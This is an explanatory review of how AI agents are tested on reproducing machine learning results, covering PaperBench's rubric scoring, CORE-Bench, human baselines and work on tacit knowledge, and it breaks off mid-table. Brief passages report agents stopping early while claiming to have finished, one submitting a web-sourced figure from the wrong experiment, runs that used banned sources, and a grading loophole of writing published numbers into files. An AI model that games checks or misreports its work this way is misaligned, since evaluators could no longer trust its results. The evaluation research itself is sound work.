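# Reproducing machine learning results from incomplete papers: what AI agents can do and how it is measured

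## What it takes to rebuild a published result from the paper alone

A machine learning paper typically describes how its authors trained and tested a model, and reports the result as a number. Replicating that result means rebuilding the experiment from the paper's text, without the authors' code, and getting the same number. Researchers have long done this to check each other's results or to use the methods themselves. It is slow because a paper almost never describes everything its authors did. Since 2025, researchers have also been giving the task to AI systems and grading their attempts. AI developers and safety evaluators watch the scores because a system that can replicate published AI research may be partway to doing its own research.

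An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, so that it can act over many steps. The program around the model, which supplies its prompts, tools and stopping rules, is called the scaffold. One paper may contain dozens of results, and an attempt can recover some and miss others. Many tests therefore use a rubric, a weighted list or tree of criteria, and have a language model, called an LLM judge, grade the attempt against it. They use an LLM judge mostly because grading by hand takes so long. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found that a human expert could need tens of hours to grade a single attempt at *PaperBench*, their test built on 20 conference papers.

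### One replication, step by step

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, uses a method called SharpZO as its running example. SharpZO adapts a vision-language model, which relates images to text, by tuning its prompt. Ordinary training would compute gradients to do this, but SharpZO only runs the model forward and compares outputs. The target is a test accuracy of 79.42% on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, using a model called CLIP ViT-B/16 and sixteen labelled training images per class. Reproducing such a number from the text alone would take roughly the following steps, however much detail the SharpZO paper gives.

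In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) scored each paper he tried to implement by how many times he had to read it before he had coded the whole algorithm. Of everything he recorded, this score had the strongest statistical link to success, and he reproduced the results of every paper that needed only one reading. The measure is a little circular, since he was probably well placed to rebuild any paper he grasped at once. The obstacles he recalled included ambiguous notation, missing steps in the algorithm, and loss functions printed without their gradients. He had to derive those gradients himself, and they did not always lead to matching results.

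The replicator then has to choose an experiment. Papers usually feature their largest model or full set of tests, which may need far more computing than anyone else has available. The sensible target is the configuration that needs the least computing while still supporting the central claim, and finding it requires an estimate of the computing time. Salunkhe and colleagues could get this estimate directly from the paper in only 20 of their 100 cases.

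Papers give the least guidance on writing the code. An equation leaves most lines of the program undecided, including the initialisation (the model's weights before training starts). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) measured how much such decisions can change a result in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. They trained three public implementations of one algorithm, TRPO, to control the same simulated running robot, using the same hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or batch size). The average final scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. The implementations differed in details that papers often omit, such as the optimiser for an auxiliary network. With another algorithm, PPO, replacing a small network with a larger one changed the score on the same robot from 2,201 to −1,180, and both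 sizes were common in the literature.

Papers can also omit details of data preparation. For the EuroSAT target, a replicator must know which sixteen images per class to train on, how to resize them and which images make up the test set. If the authors dropped damaged or ambiguous examples before testing, a replicator who keeps them will get a lower score even with a correct program. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, logged every problem they met while trying to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers. In five cases, the dataset they found online did not match the version in the paper. In four cases, the original authors had not shared their preprocessed data, and in four they had not described how they divided the data into training, validation and test sets. In a regression on these problems, mismatched versions and unexplained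 splits had the largest weights towards failure, though a sample of 22 papers makes this only suggestive.

The training run depends on the hyperparameters, and Gundersen and colleagues found these missing six times. Authors can easily leave out the learning-rate schedule. They may state a learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, but forget to mention that they raised it gradually at the start and lowered it towards the end. A replicator who holds it constant can end up with unstable training or a model that never quite settles. Settings that seem minor can also matter. In one experiment by Henderson and colleagues, an algorithm called DDPG failed to learn when they multiplied its rewards by a factor below 0.01. The settings also interact. A larger network may need a different learning rate, so a replicator with two wrong guesses cannot always find the right values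 by varying one at a time.

Training produces a series of checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different moments, and a replicator has to choose which one to test. The last checkpoint and the one that did best on validation data can give different numbers, and a paper may leave out the rule its authors used to choose. It may also leave out details of the evaluation protocol, such as the exact metric, the wording of any prompts, or the number of test examples. In reinforcement learning, some authors report the average reward and others report the maximum reached during training. A replicator who compares one with the other can mistake a faithful replication for a failure.

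Finally, the replicator must decide whether the new result matches the published one. Training involves chance, for instance in the initial weights, and a random seed fixes the random choices for one run. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on the running robot, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each. The difference between the averages was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), even though the program and settings were the same. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper in Henderson and colleagues' review had used five seeds or fewer. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) reports that some public code even includes a search for the best seed. A replicator who doesn't run such a search will usually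 fail to match a result obtained that way. Reinforcement learning is unusually noisy, so results in most other areas of machine learning should vary less between seeds.

There is also no agreed rule for how closely a reproduced result must match the published one. Raff counted a paper as replicated if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For speed-ups, he accepted the right order of magnitude, so a 300-fold speed-up would count if the paper claimed 700-fold. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. Gundersen and colleagues distinguish an identical outcome from one that differs but supports the same conclusion.

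### Rerunning released code

Running the authors' code to recover their results is easier than rebuilding them from the paper alone, because the code already contains most of the choices described above. The word "reproducibility" is used for both tasks. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) explains that the Association for Computing Machinery uses it to mean getting the reported results from the authors' code and data. Raff uses "independent reproducibility" to mean doing so without the code.

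*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether AI agents can rerun existing code. It has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest of three levels, the agent receives the code, the data and a README file. It must install the software, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the output, such as a network's test accuracy after a given round of training. The agent solves a task only if it answers every question correctly.

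Most of the trouble in such tasks comes from the software. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the original program crashed because the folder's path exceeded a system limit of 108 bytes. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's scaffold Codex CLI, traced the crash, changed one setting and got the right answer. The same model in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, ran into broken links to the data, looked up the original paper's results on the web and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment.

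In September 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the CORE-Agent scaffold and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The Claude Code score rose to 95% after the benchmark's makers corrected their grading errors, a result they announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. By June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues had tested agents on a corrected set of 39 tasks, where one scored 100% and four more scored 97.4%. The scaffold still mattered a great deal. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent.

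Those scores come only from papers whose code Siegel and colleagues had managed to run themselves, in under 45 minutes and with a fairly simple command. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) calls this selection a major limitation. There is some evidence that agents can also reproduce results from papers that were not screened this way. In a small randomised experiment, Nadgir and colleagues had five people reproduce results from 20 such papers. Working without an agent took 2.11 times as long as working with one, and in 19 of the 25 assisted sessions the agent did everything after the initial setup by itself. However, the experiment measured time and process, and had no independent check that the final answers were correct.

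In one study, agents that diagnosed and repaired a fault in the original code succeeded 95.2% of the time. Agents that abandoned the code and wrote their own version succeeded 67.8% of the time, even though they still had the original in the folder. Agents may well rewrite when a task is hard, which would exaggerate the difference, but the gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where the runs included both approaches.

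Rerunning a paper's code is much easier than replicating its result from the text, but sometimes there is no code. Salunkhe and colleagues automatically classified 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers and found that 13% came with public data and no code. Even when code is available, rerunning it repeats any mistakes it contains, as Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) observe in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. If a fresh implementation gives the same result on the same data, the result probably comes from the method rather than from one particular program.

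### The human record

Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, checked 400 papers from two leading AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, against a list of things a paper should document about its method, data and experiment. No paper documented everything, and on average the papers documented between 20% and 30% of the items in each of the three groups. Gundersen and Kjensmo did not try to rebuild any of the results. Researchers use the term underspecification for text that leaves open choices that affect the result.

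Over six years, Raff tried to replicate 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at the authors' code until he had succeeded. He replicated 162 of them, or 63.5%. That is far above the 26% that Gundersen and Kjensmo's work had implied, so a skilled reader can evidently fill in many of the details that papers omit. He succeeded more often with papers that specified their hyperparameters, but the year of publication made no difference. He did not replicate any paper that needed a computing cluster, and his longest successful attempt took four and a half years, with interruptions.

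Raff emailed questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. A natural explanation is that the papers often left out tacit knowledge, know-how that the authors relied on but did not write down. However, Pineau and colleagues point out that authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help, and Raff suspects that getting a reply may have made him try harder. Raff also made every attempt himself, so the results reflect his particular strengths, and he did not record at the time why each failure happened.

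Pineau and colleagues asked whether machine learning has a reproduction problem or only a reporting problem. They list causes of both kinds, including underspecified models, training procedures and metrics, selective reporting, and faulty statistics. They also helped run the program with which NeurIPS tried to remedy this in 2019. It combined a checklist for authors, a policy encouraging them to release code, and a challenge in which volunteers reproduced papers.

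The later study by Gundersen and colleagues found a lower success rate without code. They allowed themselves 40 hours per paper and did not contact authors. They recovered 86% of papers at least in part with both code and data, and 33% with data alone. (The numbers are small, and the total recovered fully or partly is eleven in the abstract but ten in the table of outcomes.) They gave lack of time as a cause in ten of the fifteen papers they attempted without code. Much of the gap between their 33% and Raff's 63.5% may therefore be due to the longer time he was willing to spend and the help he got from authors. Raff came to think that success or failure was the wrong thing to record, and *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) follows his suggestion by measuring how long a replication takes.

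An agent usually has a fixed budget and no one to ask about missing details. When it fails to reproduce a paper's number, the paper may have left out a necessary detail, or the agent may have built the experiment badly and not checked it. Researchers disagree about which of these stops agents more often. They also disagree about what replication scores measure, because a rubric gives credit for parts of a replication, so an agent can earn a respectable score without reproducing the paper's main result.

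## PaperBench: the task, the scoring and the results

OpenAI released PaperBench in April 2025 to measure how well AI agents can replicate recent machine learning research from scratch. The benchmark uses 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) selected for a talk or a "spotlight". Starace and colleagues wrote a rubric for each paper together with one of its authors. In total, the rubrics contain 8,316 leaf criteria, the smallest items in a rubric, and a submission passes or fails each one.

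### Choosing the papers

Starace and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen the conference's talks and spotlights, then read a random selection of the remaining papers themselves. They excluded pure theory and papers that needed more than one machine for training, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. They also required each paper to contain enough detail to replicate it from the text. They then contacted 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help with a rubric.

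This selection probably makes PaperBench easier than replication in general. It leaves out papers that need a computing cluster, none of which Raff managed to replicate. Every paper in PaperBench has an author who was willing to answer questions, and Raff did far better with such papers. A high score on PaperBench is therefore only weak evidence that an agent could replicate a vague paper whose authors don't reply.

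### The agent's task

The agent receives the paper, an addendum of clarifications, and a set of instructions. It doesn't see the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper which experiments matter most. Under the instructions, it gets partial credit, weighted by importance, and experiments introduced only in an appendix don't count. Results should follow the paper's general trends but don't have to match its numbers exactly.

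In the 2025 tests, each agent had up to 12 hours on a machine with one Nvidia A10 graphics processor. It could browse the web and had $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models, for experiments that needed them. The rules barred agents from using the authors' own code or any other online replication of the paper. After each run, Starace and colleagues searched the logs for banned web addresses and checked the hits by hand. They found violations in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs zero. A log search can't detect whether a model is reproducing code from its training data, though they thought this unlikely to affect the models of the time.

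The agent has to submit a code repository containing a script, reproduce.sh, which should install whatever the code needs, run all the experiments and save the results. After the attempt, Starace and colleagues copy the repository to a fresh machine and run the script there. Only results from this rerun count, so an agent gets no credit for numbers it saved earlier or for an experiment that worked only on its own machine. The repository can't exceed one gigabyte, which rules out submitting a large trained model in place of the code that trains it.

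The clean rerun could last up to 12 hours, but the submitted scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average. Most of the 20 papers involve training neural networks, often on several datasets. Scripts that short almost certainly did not repeat the main experiments, and many probably crashed or covered only a small part of the work.

### The rubric

Each rubric is a tree. The root is the claim that the submission has reproduced the paper, and the branches divide this into smaller and smaller requirements. In the rubric for a paper that introduces functional reward encodings, a reinforcement learning method, the branch for implementing the methods leads to a branch for the network's architecture. One leaf on that branch requires the code to rescale each reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down. Starace and colleagues kept dividing the requirements until an expert who knew the paper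 could check any leaf in less than 15 minutes. The smallest rubric has 69 leaves and the largest has 1,963.

The leaves are of three types. For a code development criterion, the judge decides whether the source code appears to implement something correctly. For an execution criterion, it decides whether a particular experiment ran during the clean rerun. For a result match criterion, it decides whether the outcome agrees with the paper. The following examples come from the rubric for a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget when someone updates it:

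- **Code development:** "Code has been written to generate predictions on the test set" of a dataset called P3, with a specified model whose answers are scored by exact match.
- **Execution:** The code for testing one of the forecasting methods, on every combination of model, dataset and fine-tuning in the paper's first table, "has been executed and the F1-scores have been recorded". (An F1 score is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses.)
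- **Result match:** The recorded scores show that "removing the frequency prior term" from this method "reduces the average F1-score for all model, dataset and fine-tuning setups".

This result match criterion concerns the direction of an effect. A replication could get noticeably different scores from the paper's and still pass, as long as removing the term made the replication's scores worse in every setup.

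The LLM judge sees different files for each type of criterion:

| File | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| reproduce.sh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of the clean rerun | No | Yes | Yes |
| Files produced by the clean rerun | No | No | Yes |

A submission without a reproduce.sh script fails every execution and result match criterion. For result matches, the judge sees only result files that changed after the clean rerun began. An agent could in principle pass these criteria with a program that writes the published numbers into a new file, because the judge doesn't see the source code when it grades results. That program should still fail the code development criteria, where the judge looks for a real implementation. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such loopholes.

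The judge in the 2025 tests was OpenAI's o3-mini, which agreed fairly well with human graders and cost about $66 per submission. It graded each leaf separately, after reading the paper, the addendum, the preceding criteria and the relevant files. If the files were too long to read together, it ranked them by relevance and read at most ten. It then described what a correct solution would look like, compared the submission with that description, and scored the leaf 1 or 0.

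### The score

Those ones and zeros pass up the tree as weighted averages. If a branch has n items directly below it, with scores S₁ to Sₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, its own score is:

S = (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The same calculation applies at every level, and the score at the root is the submission's replication score. The weights reflect how important each item is to the paper, which may have little to do with how hard the item is to implement.

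Suppose a small rubric has a methods branch with a weight of 3 and a results branch with a weight of 1. A submission passes three of the four equally weighted leaves under methods and none under results. Its score is (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) / 4, or about 56%, even though it matched none of the results.

PaperBench's headline figure is the unweighted average of the replication scores for the 20 papers. A paper with 1,963 leaves therefore counts as much as a paper with 69, so each of its leaves counts for much less.

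Together, the rubrics contain 3,674 code development leaves, 4,076 execution leaves and only 566 result match leaves. Starace and colleagues note that result matches alone would have been enough, since matching a paper's results replicates it by definition. They added the other types so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. With result matches alone, almost every agent in 2025 would have scored close to zero.

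### The addendum

Two research engineers drafted each rubric and then reviewed it with the paper's author, often over several rounds. The author explained anything they found ambiguous in the methods or results, and the explanation went into the addendum. An addendum can also list parts of the paper the agent doesn't need to replicate. For some papers, Starace and colleagues wrote a separate addendum for the judge, with reference information to help it grade accurately.

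This means the agent starts with answers that a human replicator would normally have to request by email. If a paper omitted its batch size, for example, and the author supplied it in the addendum, the agent would not have to guess it. PaperBench therefore only partly tests whether agents can cope with underspecification. Some gaps surely remain, because the engineers could ask only about omissions they noticed, and an author may not mention details that seem obvious.

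It is hard to judge how much the addenda help, because Starace and colleagues don't reproduce any of them in their paper and didn't test agents without them. Still, an agent that scores low even with the author's clarifications is less likely to have failed because the original paper was unclear, although it may have needed a detail that neither document contains.

### The results of April 2025

Starace and colleagues tested six models on all 20 papers, with three runs per paper. Their main scaffold, BasicAgent, gave the model a command line, a way to run Python, a web browser and a file reader, and let it end the run at any time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging 21.0%, followed by OpenAI's o1 with 13.2%. GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all scored 6.0% or less.

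Every model except Claude often stopped early, claiming that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. Their usual justification was that they had been asked for only a partial reproduction. The instructions told them to use all of their time, but also not to worry about failing to reproduce particular parts, which may have encouraged the misreading.

Starace and colleagues therefore tried a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which removed the option to stop and prompted the model to take one step at a time. With this scaffold, o3-mini rose from 2.6% to 8.5% and o1 rose to 24.4%, but Claude fell to 16.1%, so the two best models swapped places. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have beaten o1 with a version of BasicAgent that couldn't stop early. They didn't test that version, so it isn't clear how much of o1's improvement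 came from the extra time and how much from the prompts.

The scores for each type of criterion show where the points came from:

| Attempt | Overall | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 16.1% | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
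| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 26.0% | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

o1 scored 24.4%, the highest of any model within 12 hours, but it earned no credit for matching the papers' results. Nearly all of its score came from code that looked right to the judge. Judging from the table, code development carries more than half of the total weight, although it makes up only 44% of the leaves. Tripling o1's time to 36 hours raised its overall score by less than two points. Its code development score didn't improve, and the gains came from running more of the experiments.

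Scores also varied widely between runs and between papers. On a paper about a statistical method called sequential neural score estimation, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three runs with IterativeAgent. With the same scaffold, o1 averaged 47% on that paper and 10% on a paper about fine-tuning reinforcement learning models. A score from a single run, or from a different selection of papers, could therefore be well above or below the full average.

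### The human baseline

For comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. They collected three attempts at each of four papers and assigned participants the papers they felt most confident about. Participants received the same materials as the agents, usually had the same type of graphics processor, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. They worked part-time over four weeks. After the first week, only the best of the three attempts at each paper continued.

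On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1. The fourth paper is left out of this comparison because the best attempt at it ended after 24 hours. At first o1 was ahead, and it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but its score hardly changed after that. The humans made little progress in the early hours, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, but overtook o1 after about 24 hours.

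The comparison favours the humans somewhat. Their figure is the best of three attempts, while o1's appears to be an average over its runs, and the longest o1 run lasted 36 hours. Three papers is also a very small sample. The shape of the two curves is probably more reliable than the exact gap between them, because o1 stopped improving early and running it longer in the same way was unlikely to help much.

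The full rubric is demanding for humans too, and even their best attempts earned only 8.9% of the available credit for matching results. This doesn't mean that the papers can't be replicated, because Starace and colleagues estimate that a complete replication takes an expert at least several days, and the participants had the equivalent of two, including any time when their experiments ran unattended. The highest achievable score is also unclear. Starace and colleagues wouldn't expect even the original authors' code to score 100%, because they found that such code is often incomplete or contains bugs.

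### Later scores

In 2025, running o1 with IterativeAgent for 12 hours cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20, before grading. Developers who have published scores since then have made the test smaller or cheaper, for example by using PaperBench Code-Dev, a variant that grades only the code development criteria and skips the clean rerun.

For its system cards, the documents in which it reports on a model's capabilities and risks, OpenAI used a smaller version of PaperBench. It included only the 10 papers that needed less than 10 gigabytes of external data, gave models no web access and reported their success on a single attempt. In the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025), OpenAI reported that the model had beaten GPT-5.1. In December 2025, it reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had beaten both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Thinking. These rankings are more reliable than a comparison with the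 2025 averages, because OpenAI describes the same setup in both cards. Because scores vary so much between papers, a model's score on these 10 could differ by several points from its score on all 20. OpenAI's February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex no longer included PaperBench among the tests of whether a model could improve AI systems.

The Code-Dev scores are much higher. In August 2026, Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the models of the same name, published results for five models. It ran each model three times with BasicAgent, for up to 12 hours per run, and used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The only comparable figure from 2025 is o1's score on the same variant:

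| Model | Scaffold | Judge | Code-Dev score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (2025) | IterativeAgent | o3-mini | 43.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% |

The five newer models can be compared with each other, with some caution about the top three. Qwen was testing its own model against competitors, and it gives no margins of error. It also notes that Fable 5's results may involve "fallbacks", presumably to a different model. The scaffold may matter too, since BasicAgent put o1 at a disadvantage in 2025. Qwen3.8-Max's lead of 2.5 points is too small to show which of the three is best at replication, but the 28-point gap between Qwen3.7-Max and its successor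 is much harder to explain by chance or by the setup.

The increase since 2025 is also too large to come from the change of judge and scaffold alone. Agents have become much better at writing code that implements what a paper describes. They probably now do this better than the PhD researchers, who earned 72.4% of the code development credit on their three papers. However, those researchers were graded by a different judge and had to spend time running their experiments. Some of the increase may come from contamination, since the original code for almost all the papers is online and newer models may have trained on it.

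The 93.0% score is not comparable with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0%, which covers all three types of criterion. The newer score leaves out the two types on which every agent in 2025 scored close to zero. A Code-Dev score is not direct evidence that the code runs or reproduces the paper's results.

PaperBenchX, which the company UniPat AI released in 2026, is a separate benchmark from PaperBench despite its name. It has 93 tasks, each based on a different research paper, and its headline figure is the share of papers that the agent fully reproduces. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 of them (13.98%), according to 量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026). That figure is similar to the PaperBench averages of 2025, but it counts only full reproductions, while a PaperBench average can consist almost entirely of partial credit.

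## The view that missing information is the main obstacle

An agent may fail to replicate a paper because the paper leaves out information the agent needs. On this view, agents already write code well enough, and the main obstacle is the number of unstated choices that affect a result. Agents' high scores for code on PaperBench and their low rate of full reproduction on PaperBenchX fit this explanation, although poor checking could produce the same pattern.

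### How unstated choices add up

Suppose a paper omits ten choices that all affect its result, and a replicator has a 90% chance of guessing each one correctly. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the replicator misses the result about two times in three. With twenty such choices, the chance of getting them all right falls to 12%, and improving each guess to 95% raises it only to 36%.

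The odds are often better in practice. Many omitted choices barely affect the result, and several values of a setting may work equally well. If only three of the ten choices matter, the chance of success is 73%. The guesses are also rarely independent, because someone who knows a field's conventions tends to get many of them right together. A replicator can also run the experiment, compare the outcome with the published number and try again.

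Guessing correctly can be harder when the missing choices interact, because the replicator may have to search through combinations of them. Ten choices with two options each have 1,024 combinations. Two wrong guesses can also cancel out and produce the published number.

### Twelve versions of one astronomy study

In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a few unspecified choices can change a single result. They had agents reproduce a 2022 paper about old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. Every run recovered the paper's main finding, that stars with few heavy elements cluster towards the centre. The runs did not match its estimate of how widely these stars spread, about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light years).

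The description of the method left three choices open: how to select the stars (three reasonable ways), how to treat the sky near the plane of the galaxy (two ways), and whether to correct a small systematic error in the parallaxes, the measurements from which astronomers calculate distances. Wang and colleagues fixed all twelve combinations in advance and ran every one. The estimates ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one combination matched the target of about 2.70. All twelve programs ran successfully, so an agent that chose wrongly would have seen no error message.

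However, the paper contained the size of the parallax correction, +0.02 milliarcseconds. The agents had read this number but didn't realise that it applied to the distance calculation until the twelve runs had shown how much the correction mattered. Wang and colleagues suspect that an experienced astronomer might have found the connection obvious. Some of the information that seemed to be missing was therefore in the paper, but the agents had failed to use it.

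The same team also examined 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*. Two models went through each paper, another agent reconciled their findings, and a human expert reviewed them. In 11 of the 13, they found at least one ambiguity that would force a replicator to make a choice the text didn't settle. One paper gave three different sizes for what seemed to be the same set of simulations: 330, 1,000 and 200. Others omitted the software version or settings needed to measure the shapes of galaxies.

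This is better evidence that ambiguity is common than that it stops agents from succeeding. Wang and colleagues measured how the open choices affected only one quantity in one paper, and many of the ambiguities in the other 13 papers may make little difference. Some may be errors in the text that the software extracted from the papers. The preprint leaves the models' names blank, so it isn't clear how capable the agents were.

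### When a paper and its code disagree

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) provides more direct evidence from machine learning. It contains 92 real discrepancies between papers, mostly in AI, and their code, drawn from published reproduction attempts and problems that users reported on GitHub. Baumgärtner and Gurevych included a discrepancy only if it meaningfully changed the method, the experiment or the mathematics, and excluded bugs, routine programming details and default hyperparameters that a user could reset to the paper's values. They had GPT-5 create another 543 discrepancies by altering real code.

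In 55% of the real cases, the code did something different from what the paper described. In the rest, either the paper omitted an important part of the code or the code omitted a step in the paper. One example involves FiLM, a technique in which one input controls how a network scales and shifts its internal features. The paper describes two small networks that compute the scale and the shift directly. The code then squeezes both values to between 0 and 1, so the network cannot amplify a feature or shift it downwards.

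A replicator who followed that paper exactly would build a different model. The chance of guessing such a choice correctly is far below 90%, because nothing in the text shows that a guess is needed. However, some of the code in the collection comes from other researchers who reimplemented a method, and in those cases the discrepancy may be their mistake.

A single paper can have several of these problems. Baumgärtner and Gurevych counted 129 discrepancies in 20 papers on language and vision, or more than six per paper. The count includes discrepancies they already knew about and others that models found and they verified. The rate in ordinary papers is probably lower, because every paper in their dataset had at least one known discrepancy. They didn't test how much each discrepancy changed the results.

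Discrepancies between a paper and its code are hard to find even with access to both. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models the paper and the code, and the best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. Models had the most trouble with details missing from the paper. They could check each step in the paper against the code, but to find important omissions they had to distinguish them from the many code details that authors can reasonably leave out. Newer models may do better. An agent that has only the paper can't make this comparison.

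### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

If the authors' code isn't available, an agent may still be able to find some of the missing details elsewhere. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, classify these details by what an agent needs in order to recover them. They define four levels of resources, each of which includes everything in the level before:

- **R0:** the paper itself.
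- **R1:** the papers it cites, with their code.
- **R2:** feedback from running the replication, such as error messages, training logs and scores.
- **R3:** a wider group of papers that use similar methods, with their code and the feedback from replicating them.

Let Φ be the set of decisions needed to rebuild the paper's code, and let R ⊢ φ mean that the agent can correctly make decision φ with resources R. The paper's tacit knowledge, K, is then the set of decisions that the agent can't make with the paper alone but can make with everything in R3:

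K = {φ ∈ Φ : R0 ⊬ φ and R3 ⊢ φ}

Li and colleagues divide this set into three kinds, whose names they take from the sociologist Harry Collins. The kind depends on the level at which the agent can first make the decision:

| Kind | First recoverable at | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | R1 | A new recommender system reuses a component from an earlier one, and its authors assume that readers know how the component works. |
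| Somatic | R2 | The training log shows that learning is unstable, so the replicator changes the learning-rate schedule. |
| Collective | R3 | Researchers in a field all prepare their data in a certain way, and no single paper explains it. |

"Somatic" here refers to the practical sense that a researcher develops by running experiments, which is difficult to put into words.

The definition depends on the agent. A strong agent might make a decision from the paper alone where a weaker one would need the code of an earlier paper, so the same omission would count as tacit knowledge only for the weaker agent. This makes it hard to separate missing information from lack of ability, even in theory. The definition also excludes anything an agent can't recover with R3, such as an odd choice that appears only in the paper's own code. The change to FiLM may be an example.

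### Recovering the missing details

Zhao, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoReproduce*, had already built a system that searches for missing details in earlier work. AutoReproduce picks the three most relevant papers that its target cites, downloads them with any public code, and uses the relevant files as examples. To test it, Zhao and colleagues compared its results on 13 papers with those of the official code. Their measure, the performance gap, is:

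gap = |P_official − P_agent| / max(P_official, P_agent)

P is each program's score. If the official code has an accuracy of 80% and the replication has 72%, the gap is 10% of the official score. A program that doesn't run scores 0, so the gap is 100%.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoReproduce had an average gap of 31.62%, which rose to 39.59% without the cited papers and their code. Human evaluators found that the system usually got the overall architecture right but often got smaller details wrong, such as how far a filter moves across an image at each step. Zhao and colleagues note that papers often omit the learning-rate schedule, which makes exact results hard to reproduce.

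Li and colleagues went further with PaperRepro, a system that has a separate method for each kind of tacit knowledge. It starts by having five LLM reviewers rank the cited papers by how useful their code would be. It averages the rankings, penalises papers on which the reviewers disagree, and keeps the best few.

To recover relational knowledge, PaperRepro compares the target paper with the code of each paper it has kept. It identifies which components it can reuse, which it must adapt and which it must write from scratch. For example, the recommender system PGL needs a component that links similar items. PaperRepro could reuse one from an earlier system, FREEDOM, or adapt one from another, LATTICE. It reused FREEDOM's, which is consistent with PGL's official code. In its first drafts for recommender and time-series papers, more than 70% of the code came from earlier work.

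PaperRepro then runs the draft to recover somatic knowledge. It reads the errors, logs and scores, edits the code and reruns it until the result is close enough to the target or its attempts run out. This can help it work out the training schedule or find safeguards against numerical errors.

To gather collective knowledge, the agent practises on other papers before the test. It groups them by how similar their methods are, tries to replicate every paper in a group, and looks for practices that recur in about half of them or more. It keeps only the practices that improve its replications of a separate set of papers. In one area of recommender research, the first round produced basic engineering rules, such as keeping all the data on the same device. Later rounds produced training techniques and then broader advice about simplifying the model.

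Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 papers about recommender systems, time series and graph learning, all released in 2025 or later. They compared it with AutoReproduce, two general coding agents (ReAct and OpenHands) and two other systems for turning papers into code (Paper2Code and DeepCode). Every system used Claude Opus 4.5 and had up to two hours per attempt. These are the averages over the ten types of task in the test:

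| System | Average gap to the official code |
|---|---|
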